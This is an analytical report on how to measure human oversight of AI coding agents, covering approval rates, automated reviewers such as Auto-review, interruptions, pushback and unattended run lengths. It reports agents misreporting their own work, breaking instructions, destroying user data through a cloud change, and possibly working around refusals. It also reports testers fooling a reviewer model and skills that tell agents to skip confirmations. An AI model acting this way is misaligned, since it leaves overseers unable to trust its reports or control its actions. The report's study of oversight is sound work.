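| Automated reviewer | 3,960 | Ran |
| Automated reviewer | 20 | Blocked |
| Person | 20 | 19 ran, 1 refused |

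Prompt coverage has fallen from 10% to 0.2%, and the auto-approval share is 99.6%. That share would be about the same in a permission-skipping mode, but no model would have examined the 3,980 calls that went to the reviewer here.

The block rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block by auto mode. The invented team's 20 blocks make up 0.2% of its actions, but if they fell in ten of its 100 sessions, 10% of its sessions would include a block.

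### The sandbox in Codex

In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. An automated reviewer called Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have produced 720 stops, 240 times as many. For OpenAI's internal use in general, Trębacz and colleagues put the reduction at roughly 200 times.

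Auto-review has two reported approval rates, 99.1% of the actions that needed review and 99.93% of all actions. The second rate depends almost entirely on the size of the sandbox. If 7.2% of actions need review and the reviewer refuses 0.9% of those, it refuses about 0.065% of all actions. A company could raise the overall rate by enlarging the sandbox, even if the reviewer's decisions stayed the same.

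The 99.1% also can't be compared with an approval rate for people. OpenAI's sample contained only requests that users had approved, while an approval rate for people is calculated from all requests, including those they turned down.

### Why rules and models need their own columns

OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent works within the same limits, but a model now decides whether it may go beyond them. If a company counted every reviewed action as human oversight, its ratio would stay at 7.2% after the swap, even though people now made almost none of the decisions. If it ignored the model's decisions, the 713 approved requests would look unchecked. Putting the model's decisions in their own column avoids both errors.

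Approvals by rule should also have a separate count, since a rule may allow commands its author didn't foresee. The time a person spends writing the rule is human attention and should count as control in advance, but the approvals that result from the rule should not.

Approvals by people and by models should be counted in separate columns, even though a model may be the better reviewer, because people and models fail in different ways. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so a company might reasonably prefer it, and each column's catch rate should be measured too. But a gap in a shared model reviewer's instructions affects everyone who uses it, while a tired developer endangers one project. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

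Some decisions involve both a person and a model. In Claude Code, the reviewer model blocks a push if the user has written "don't push", and a user can often clear a block by naming the blocked action and its exact target. In Codex, a user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer model checks the retry and may refuse it again. The log should record such a case as one action with two decisions, one human and one automated.

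### What Anthropic reports about Claude Code

Anthropic has published most of the available figures on approvals, and they have several different denominators.

| Published in 2026 | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 20%, rising to over 40% | Sessions with full auto-approval, for users with fewer than 50 sessions and for those with 750 |
| March | 93% | Permission prompts that users accepted |
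| August | 97% | Permission prompts that users accepted |
| August | 39% | Plans that users rejected |
| August | 49.5% | Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands |
| August | 62% | Users who had skipped permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands |
| August | 25% | Interactive sessions that started in permission-skipping mode |

Anthropic's February figures predate auto mode, so no automated reviewer replaced the user in those sessions. In autumn 2026, a session without manual approvals could have the same label even if a model checked every risky command. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default in February, so part of the rise with experience may come from users configuring the product to match a preference they had from the start.

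The August figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes how users had been reducing the number of prompts. Some of their allow rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can also delete files or send data. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Anthropic also reports that the share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

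Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex with its protections off. Anthropic's auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule allowing a single test command. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules to suspend can never be complete.

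The 97% approval rate covers almost none of the actions in the quarter of sessions that start with permissions skipped, because those sessions produce hardly any prompts. If 25 of the hypothetical team's 100 sessions ran that way, with 100 calls each, the rate would leave out nearly all of those 2,500 actions.

Between March and August the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%, though neither post gives the sample or period behind its figure. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have made fewer proposals worth refusing. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, recalls in an interview on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that with an early model she read every prompt very carefully and often said no, and that she delegated more as the models improved.

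The approval rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a team refuses 30 of its 1,000 prompts, then writes a rule that removes 500 prompts it would have accepted. It now accepts 470 of 500, and its approval rate drops from 97% to 94%. The lower rate makes the team look more critical, but it is refusing the same 30 actions and examining half as many.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic argues that an approval rate of 97% suggests many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. How much the rate can show depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are for dangerous actions, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of safe actions that the person refuses for other reasons. Then

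approval rate = 1 − [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*]

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous action and nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, while one who accepts everything without reading approves 100%. Over 1,000 prompts, the two would typically disagree on only one.

An approval rate of 97% is equally ambiguous. If ten of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, a careful reviewer might refuse all ten, along with 290 harmless actions they did not want. A careless reviewer who approved all ten dangerous actions and refused 300 harmless ones would have the same approval rate. Distinguishing the two reviewers requires knowing which actions were dangerous. Anthropic knew this in a test where it planted dangerous commands among the prompts shown to paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of those commands.

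Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they look harder at plans. This may be right, but a plan covers many steps and so gives the user more to object to. If a plan had 16 steps and the user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would reject it 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of the time, so the gap could arise even if users scrutinized each step equally. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to revise it, since the option in Claude Code is "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change.

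### Why people widen permissions

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views may be over-represented. The answers are also self-reported, and respondents may have under-reported carelessness.

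Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing each request defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others described too many requests to read, familiar prompts they had stopped noticing, and deadlines.

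Some people had more considered reasons. In the survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment and 81.3% when the access had clear bounds. Someone who stops reading prompts because the agent works in a sandbox is relying on the sandbox for protection instead, but a fall in prompt coverage doesn't distinguish that person from one who stopped because they got tired.

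In the survey, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. The software might not enforce these limits. A user who would refuse any request to open a password file but allows all Python commands outside a sandbox has in practice allowed a script that opens it.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a lasting preference. An earlier experiment they cite is consistent with this, since people who could set standing rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them. Any system that learns from past clicks when to stop asking could therefore turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

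Counts of refusals can also be misleading. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or had worked around the refusals. A log of refusals shows how many times someone objected, but not whether the agent respected the objections.

### Written instructions not to ask

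Agents also take instructions from files that somebody else wrote, such as skills. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches its description, and developers copy skills freely. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub projects for lines that reduce human control, such as "push the tag without confirmation".

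They split the skills into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, and used 36 search patterns to find passages that might concern oversight. They labelled 2,097 of these by hand, with a language model as a second coder for some, and trained a classifier to label the rest. It found at least one instruction that loosens oversight in 5.8% of skills, or about 88,000. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier misses more of these instructions than it wrongly flags. Instructions that tighten oversight appeared in 16.9% of skills.

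In the hand-labelled sample, about a third of the loosening instructions told the agent to use a command option that suppresses prompts or overrides a check, such as "--yes". Another 27% told it to skip a confirmation, and 16% told it not to stop. About 70% applied unconditionally, not just in a test environment or after the user had agreed. Skills that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction as other skills with a similar amount of text about oversight. They did not have more tightening instructions to compensate.

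Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with loosening instructions held half of all the copies. People who edited a copy rarely changed its instructions about oversight. Correcting a few original skills could therefore help many users, if they update their copies. The study measured how common these instructions are in public files, but not how often agents load or follow them.

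A skill's effect on an oversight ratio depends on what enforces the check. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt for a risky command regardless of a skill's instructions. But if the agent would have asked only because of its instructions, a line in a skill can remove the question, and the permission log won't record the change. A skill can also cause an agent to bypass an enforced check, for example by adding a command option that skips the tests before a code change. By default, auto mode's reviewer blocks commands with options that disable a safety guard. An organisation that wants to know why its agents ask fewer questions should record which skills they loaded.

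### The change of defaults in 2026

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an option that users had to turn on. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In early June Anthropic added it, again as an option, for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

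Anthropic extended the default to every plan and provider with version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described that version on 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This change reaches people who use agents for work other than programming.

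In late November, manual mode was still the starting mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for users who had chosen it as their default. Runs started by another program, with no person at the interface, also began in manual mode unless someone set a different one. In those runs, the software refused any call that needed approval unless a rule or the controlling program had approved it. An analyst should not count these refusals as human decisions.

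To separate the effect of the new default from changes in people's habits, an organisation can record whether each session's setting came from the default, the user or an administrator, and follow people whose setting did not change.

Some users go back to closer review when the stakes are high. One engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each tool call himself when working on production infrastructure. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but approves each step himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code. Prompt coverage averaged over all their work would be close to zero despite these checks, so a team with similar habits should calculate it separately for production systems and for messages to other people.

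## Counting human interruptions and the agent's own questions

A developer in auto mode may go a whole day without seeing a permission prompt, but can still press Esc to stop the agent, answer a question it asks, or look at the result and tell it to try again. Prompt coverage and approval rates don't include these events, so they need their own counts.

| Event | What happens | Sign in a log | Main denominator |
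|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A person stops the agent while it is working | A marker that the user cancelled the work | Turns |
| Clarification request | The agent stops of its own accord to ask the person something | A call to a question tool, or a question in the agent's reply | Turns |
| Pushback | A person objects to the work after the agent has stopped | The meaning of the person's next message | Messages that follow some agent work |

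The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for permission prompts. The 8,601 clarifying questions that Baumann and colleagues counted in SWE-chat are about 3.8 per 100 turns, 48 per 100 sessions or 0.4 per 100 tool calls. The share of turns is still the best default, because a rate per session rises when sessions get longer, even if nobody behaves differently. A rate per action is also useful, because more can go wrong in a turn with 100 actions than in a turn with two.

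When calculating the pushback rate, analysts should leave out the first message of each session, because the user has nothing to object to yet. SWE-chat has about 13 messages per session. If its published pushback rate of 46% includes first messages, leaving them out would raise it to about 50%.

### Detecting each event

Some products record interruptions ambiguously. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Interrupted terminal tool result can't distinguish “cancelled at approval prompt” vs “cancelled mid-execution”*, describes a case that Cursor's staff confirmed. The software recorded the same message whether the user had dismissed a command at the permission prompt or stopped it while it was running. Dismissing a command is a refusal and belongs in the approval rate, while stopping a running one is an interruption. Elapsed time can help, because a command that normally takes one second but sat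 for 33 probably never started. For slow commands there is no way to tell. Anthropic's documented telemetry for Claude Code avoids part of this problem by recording "user_reject" and "user_abort" as different decision sources.

People can also redirect an agent without stopping it. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, a message sent in "steer" mode reaches the agent at the next safe point and leaves the current action running. According to xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts*, sending a queued message in its coding tool normally cancels the turn, but steers the agent if the user has set it a long-running goal. The same correction would count as an interruption in one setting but not in the other. Steering messages should be counted separately, especially when a product has just introduced them.

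Claude Code has a dedicated tool for asking the user a question. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software kit receive permission requests and questions through the same function, so they have to check the tool's name to tell them apart. A question that the agent writes at the end of its reply does not create a tool call.

Pushback is the hardest to detect because it depends on meaning. In the project logs behind *Ask, Don't Equip*, 12 of the 19 corrections were phrased as questions. A search for words such as "wrong" or "undo" could easily miss them.

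### What Anthropic found

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets the rise as part of a shift from approving steps to monitoring the agent, but acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

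The rise might disappear if interruptions were counted per action instead of per turn. In Anthropic's later study, each message from a novice led to about five actions on average, and each message from an expert led to about 12. If those averages also applied to the new and experienced users here, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. This comparison is rough, because one study grouped people by past sessions and the other by apparent expertise. But it shows that someone can interrupt a larger share of turns and still interrupt less often per action.

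Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures have a different denominator from the 5% and 9%, and "intervention" may cover more than stopping the agent midway. The average could also fall just because sessions got shorter. If they had shrunk from 54 turns to 33, for example, people would have intervened once every ten turns in both months.

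Human interruptions and Claude Code's requests for clarification both became more common as tasks got harder, but the requests rose faster. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the summary of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it on the most complex tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the model may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

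Anthropic had a model group the reasons for both kinds of stop. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
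| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of interruptions (the last three rows) need not involve any mistake by the agent. The listed reasons don't include stopping a dangerous action, although some such cases could fall under corrections or among the 32% of interruptions not listed. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often people prevent harm.

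### What SWE-chat found

Baumann and colleagues counted the same events in the Claude Code sessions of SWE-chat. They report results separately for sessions in which the person wrote all the committed code, sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of it, and sessions in which both contributed.

| Event | Share of turns in SWE-chat |
|---|---|
| The agent asked for clarification | 3.0% to 3.2% |
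| The user interrupted | 3.5% to 5.2% |
| The user pushed back afterwards | About 46% |

Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything as when they wrote the code themselves. All three shares stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default permission setting during that period.

The pushback figure is much less certain than the other two. It comes from a small language model that matched expert labels on only 79 of 100 test messages when deciding whether a message was pushback at all. If that sample is representative, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if all 21 errors were false alarms, to about 67%, if all were missed cases. The model was instructed to lean towards pushback when an uncertain case contained words such as "broken" or "you missed", and to count changes of mind, such as a user deciding to skip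 the tests, which may have nothing to do with the agent's performance.

The pushback rate was 41% in the first release of SWE-chat and 46% in the larger release. Since the rate within the larger release is fairly stable over time, the rise is probably due more to the change in sample than to growing dissatisfaction.

### Why the two sources disagree

Anthropic and SWE-chat report broadly similar interruption rates. SWE-chat's overall rate of 4.5% is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, while in SWE-chat interruptions were about 1.5 times as common as questions.

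Different definitions could account for much of this gap. Baumann and colleagues identify clarification requests by calls to the question tool. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping also includes requests for test results, credentials and approval, which an agent can make in an ordinary reply. Choices between approaches and clarifications of vague requests, the most natural uses of the question tool, make up only 48% of the stops. If Anthropic counted only those, its rate of stops would fall from twice the rate of interruptions to about the same rate.

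The definition of an interruption may differ too. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented a finished plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of tool calls. Many of these users were probably rejecting the plan. Excluding these turns would lower the interruption rate from 4.5% to about 3.8%, still above the question rate.

A sample's question rate also depends on its mix of tasks. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in only 2.7% when the user wanted to understand or test code. The two datasets also cover different users. Anthropic's data cover interactive use of the whole product, while SWE-chat covers 589 users who chose to publish their logs. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the project of the company that makes the logging tool.

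Product versions are a less convincing explanation. Anthropic's data end in early 2026, before auto mode began to discourage clarifying questions. If that change explained SWE-chat's lower question rate, the rate should have fallen during the year, but it barely moved. This evidence is limited because the logging tool only launched publicly in February and the overlap with Anthropic's period is short.

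Researchers could test the main explanation by applying Anthropic's broader definition to the public SWE-chat transcripts. Until someone does, neither result settles whether Claude Code or its users stop work more often.

### Whether the agent's questions help

An agent can ask more questions without giving people more useful control. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found that on tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or less. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

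Some questions led to worse results. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The task failed because the website only had data for 2024. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should seek clarification, GPT-5.2 asked questions far more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. Its questions were also more specific, so vague wording does not explain the difference.

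An agent can also ask a question as a way to finish early. In the logs of *Ask, Don't Equip*, the agent asked the developer 35 structured questions, 24 of which offered the option to accept the current state or stop. A log should therefore record what the agent asked and whether the answer changed what it did next.

### How developers notice and correct mistakes

Tang and colleagues studied what goes wrong before a developer objects. In 20,574 sessions, they identified 16,118 episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns between developer and agent that are visible in the developer's messages. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%. An episode could fall into more than one category.

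Developers often noticed a problem only when they used the result. One asked an agent to confirm that a task was finished, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column. Reading the agent's final report more closely would not have revealed the missing column, because the report was wrong.

Most episodes only wasted effort and reduced trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, an agent changed a cloud configuration and destroyed user data. The developer objected forcefully, but only after the data were gone. Pushback can stop a mistake from spreading or recurring, but only an interruption or a refused permission request can prevent the action.

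The transcripts show a resolution in 1,504 episodes, or 9%. The agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91% of these, the developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers' continuing review. But the 3% is a weak measure of how often agents catch their own errors, because the data exclude mistakes the agent fixed before the developer objected.

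Tang and colleagues' episode rate, 0.05 per turn in command-line sessions and 0.13 in code editors, is also far below SWE-chat's pushback rate of almost half of turns. The two datasets partly overlap, so definitions must explain much of the difference. One episode can include several complaints, and Tang and colleagues discarded claims that the conversation did not support, while SWE-chat's labels cover every redirection.

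Episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. If both trends continue, people who rely on an agent's summary will have fewer problems to catch, but a larger share of those problems may not show up in the summary.

### Watching the agent and reading its requests

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they supervise coding agents. Another 380 of the 583 submissions were screened out, many because the respondent finished implausibly fast. Of the 203 developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. This is much more active supervision than Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about in interviews a year earlier, though people may overstate how closely they watch.

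Developers' most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. When developers were asked where an agent should stop and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

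Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

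One possible explanation is that developers who expect to catch problems while watching the agent pay less attention to permission prompts. Wu and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis for future studies, but it was not established by the survey, which relied on self-reports from a single point in time. If the hypothesis is right, a team with many interruptions could have a low catch rate at its permission prompts, and adding the two kinds of oversight together would overstate its protection. A team could test this by comparing each developer's interruption rate with how many planted dangerous requests they refuse.

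### What a fall in interruptions can mean

Suppose the invented team's interruptions fall from 90 to 45 per 1,000 turns. The table shows hypothetical figures for four possible causes of this drop. The last column counts faults that someone outside the team finds by checking the same amount of finished work each time.

| Situation | Interruptions | Pushback | Agent's questions | Faults found by an outside check |
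|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 90 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | 45 | 200 | 30 | 10 |
| People watch less but review as carefully afterwards | 45 | 440 | 30 | 20 |
| People watch less and review less | 45 | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| The agent asks before it goes wrong | 45 | 360 | 90 | 20 |

More questions or more pushback would point to two of these causes. But a better agent and a less attentive team produce identical figures in the first three columns. Only the outside check distinguishes them, because people have to notice a problem before they interrupt or push back.

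Anthropic's staff intervened less as the agent's success rate rose, which favours the explanation that the agent improved. This evidence is incomplete because the success rate covered only the hardest tasks, while interventions were averaged over all sessions. Another limitation is that a model judged success from the session transcripts. If users had become less critical, the transcripts would have contained fewer complaints, and the model might have rated the work more highly.

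Automated correction can also lower the interruption count. *Wink* (2026) describes a system in which a second model watches a coding agent and sends it a correction when it departs from its instructions. In one case the agent was examining code by hand although the user had told it to use a particular review tool, and the second model's message corrected it. The system's developers tested it in a production environment that serves thousands of programmers. With such a system, people may interrupt less even if the main agent makes as many mistakes as before, so the log should count automated corrections separately.

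A team's interruption rate can also change because different people are doing the work. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with about 2% for differences between types of activity. The rate could therefore halve because a few vigilant people were away. Comparing the same people on similar tasks before and after the fall would rule this out.

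## Measuring how long agents run unattended

Unattended run length is the time or number of actions between a human input and the next point at which the agent stops. If nobody interrupts it, the agent stops when it finishes or needs to ask something. The time shows how long a mistake could go unnoticed, and the number of actions shows how much the agent could do in the meantime. Most published figures are in minutes.

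### Why minutes and actions diverge

Zhu and colleagues found that each pass through the agent loop in TraceLab took an average of about 12 seconds for the model and 17 seconds for the tools. Suppose, in round numbers, that an agent takes 40 actions in sequence, each with 10 seconds of model time and 15 seconds of tool time.

| Version of the run | Minutes | Actions | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
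| As described | 16.7 | 40 | 2.4 |
| The model writes 2.5 times as fast | 12.7 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Four subagents share the work equally | 4.2 | 40 | 9.6 |
| One command also waits three hours for an outside test | 196.7 | 40 | 0.2 |

The 2.5-fold speed-up is Anthropic's figure for the fast mode of its Opus 4.6 model. Using four subagents shortens the run by three quarters, although the agent does the same amount of work without human input. A developer who looked at the screen every five minutes would check the original run three times and miss the parallel one.

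Slow tools have the opposite effect. Calls longer than a minute make up only 4% of tool calls in TraceLab but 85% of all tool time. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code telemetry, examined a small sample of very long runs. One lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process. In another, the agent only ran a scheduled check every ten minutes. Jellyfish Research distinguishes wall minutes, which include idle gaps, from active minutes, in which the software showed some activity. Its published percentiles are in wall minutes, so they include such waiting.

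### Where a run begins and ends

Anthropic times a turn from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. These endpoints don't include permission prompts, so one turn can contain several approvals, each of which starts a new unattended run. A 45-minute turn with no prompts is a single unattended run, but one with eight evenly spaced prompts contains nine runs of five minutes each.

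This may explain a figure in Anthropic's customer stories, where Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode, now the default, than under the previous default. Vorwerck attributes this to sessions pausing less often, which suggests that "interruptions" include permission prompts. Vorwerck gives no times in minutes and does not say whether the figure compares means or medians. Agents could work nine times longer between pauses even if their turns did not get longer.

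Clarification requests cause a similar problem. Anthropic counts a question as the end of a turn, but in SWE-chat a turn is complete only when the agent gives its response, so the time a user takes to answer appears to count as part of the turn. Baumann and colleagues found a question in about 3% of Claude Code turns. If users took an hour to answer one in 30 of those questions, about one turn in a thousand would last at least an hour. That would be enough to produce a 99.9th percentile of about an hour even if no agent had worked that long.

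Some runs have no recorded end because the log stops while the agent is still working. Suppose four runs ended after 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes, and the log stopped 30 minutes into a fifth. The median is 30 minutes whether the analyst drops the unfinished run or treats it as ending at 30 minutes. Both methods tend to underestimate run length, because a long run is more likely than a short one to be under way when the log stops.

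The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, corrects for this. It estimates the share of runs that last longer than a time *t* as

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d* ÷ *n*) over every time up to *t* at which a run ended

where *n* is the number of runs still under way just before that time and *d* is the number that ended then. In the example, the share falls to 4/5 at 10 minutes, to 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% at 20 minutes, and to 60% × 1/2 = 30% at 40 minutes. It first drops below half at 40 minutes, so that is the median.

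The method assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to how long the run would have lasted. This is reasonable for the end of a log but not for an interruption, since people often stop an agent because it is slow or stuck. An interruption counts as the end of the run when measuring how long the agent ran, and as a cut-off only when estimating how long it could have continued alone.

### Medians and extreme percentiles

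The median turn in TraceLab lasted 38 seconds, but the mean was 4.3 minutes. The shorter half of turns therefore accounted for at most 7% of the agents' running time, while the longest tenth, which each lasted at least 6.4 minutes, accounted for at least a third.

Researchers therefore look at extreme percentiles, especially the 99.9th, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Estimating these percentiles reliably takes a lot of data. The invented team has 1,000 turns a week, so its weekly 99.9th percentile would be roughly the length of its longest turn. A small team would get a steadier figure from the share of turns that last over, say, 30 minutes.

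Rapid growth in users can distort an extreme percentile as well as an average. If a user base doubles and the new users are as active as established users but never start a long run, the overall 99.9th percentile drops to the 99.8th percentile for established users.

Means have the opposite weakness, because a few records can dominate them. In SWE-chat, the mean turn lasted 6.3 minutes when the user wanted code written or changed and 3.5 minutes when the user wanted to understand or test code. Yet nine in ten Claude Code turns ended within a minute and a half. Either a few turns lasted many hours, or the other agents in the data ran much longer than Claude Code.

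### The trend through 2025 and 2026

| Source | Period | Median turn | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | – | From under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | – |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | – | 55 minutes |

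Most turns are short in all the sources, although Jellyfish Research's median is less informative than it looks. Its formula adds a minute to every turn, so the median cannot be below one minute. The sources differ much more on the longest turns. One in a hundred turns lasted at least 44 minutes among the computer systems researchers in TraceLab, compared with roughly one in a thousand among Claude Code users in general.

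The clearest increase is in Anthropic's data, where the 99.9th percentile of run time nearly doubled in about three months while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because its user base doubled by mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reads Anthropic's chart as showing a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out in February.

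The evidence that runs kept getting longer after that is less clear. Baumann and colleagues' data from January to September show a stable median run length and a fluctuating 99.9th percentile, although they write that agents work autonomously for longer. Jellyfish Research attributes longer runs to new models. In its data, the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes it reports for Opus 4.6. Users may have tested the new model on unusually long jobs and then gone back to their normal work.

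Agents can do more work alone even when the length of their unattended runs stays the same. Faster models and subagents produce more actions per minute, which may explain part of the rise in tool calls per prompt between the two releases of SWE-chat. An organisation that tracked only minutes could miss this growth.

### Parallel, cloud and overnight runs

The most active users increasingly run several agents at once. According to Cursor, 86.6% of users in its most engaged group started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. On 29 June 2026, 81% of its power users used subagents, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. If a developer runs three agents for the same 20 minutes, the agents do 60 minutes of work, but the developer is away from any one of them for at most 20 minutes. Adding up run lengths therefore measures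 the amount of unattended work, not how long the developer was away.

Agents that run in the cloud can continue after a developer closes their laptop, but many still need further instructions. Cursor found that in June 2026, about a third of single-turn cloud-agent conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Some of this gap may be because people abandon unpromising work early. Projects accepted 59% of the pull requests from the longer conversations, compared with 67% of those from single-turn conversations.

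The longest run in Anthropic's customer stories took place at Nuro, the self-driving company. An engineer there started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The run lasted more than seven times as long as SWE-chat's 99.9th percentile. Anthropic chose it for a marketing article, so it isn't evidence of how often such runs succeed. The job was well suited to unattended work because the agent was improving a system against a numerical score and could check its own progress. In the same article, an engineer at Gusto works in bursts of about twenty minutes.

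### Running time, task length and human absence

Run length and the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measure different things, though people often compare them. Neither measures how long a person was away.

| Situation | How long the agent runs | How long the task would take a person | How long the agent runs with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer watches an agent trace a difficult fault | 1 hour | 5 hours | 0 |
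| A developer requests a small fix and goes to lunch for an hour | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
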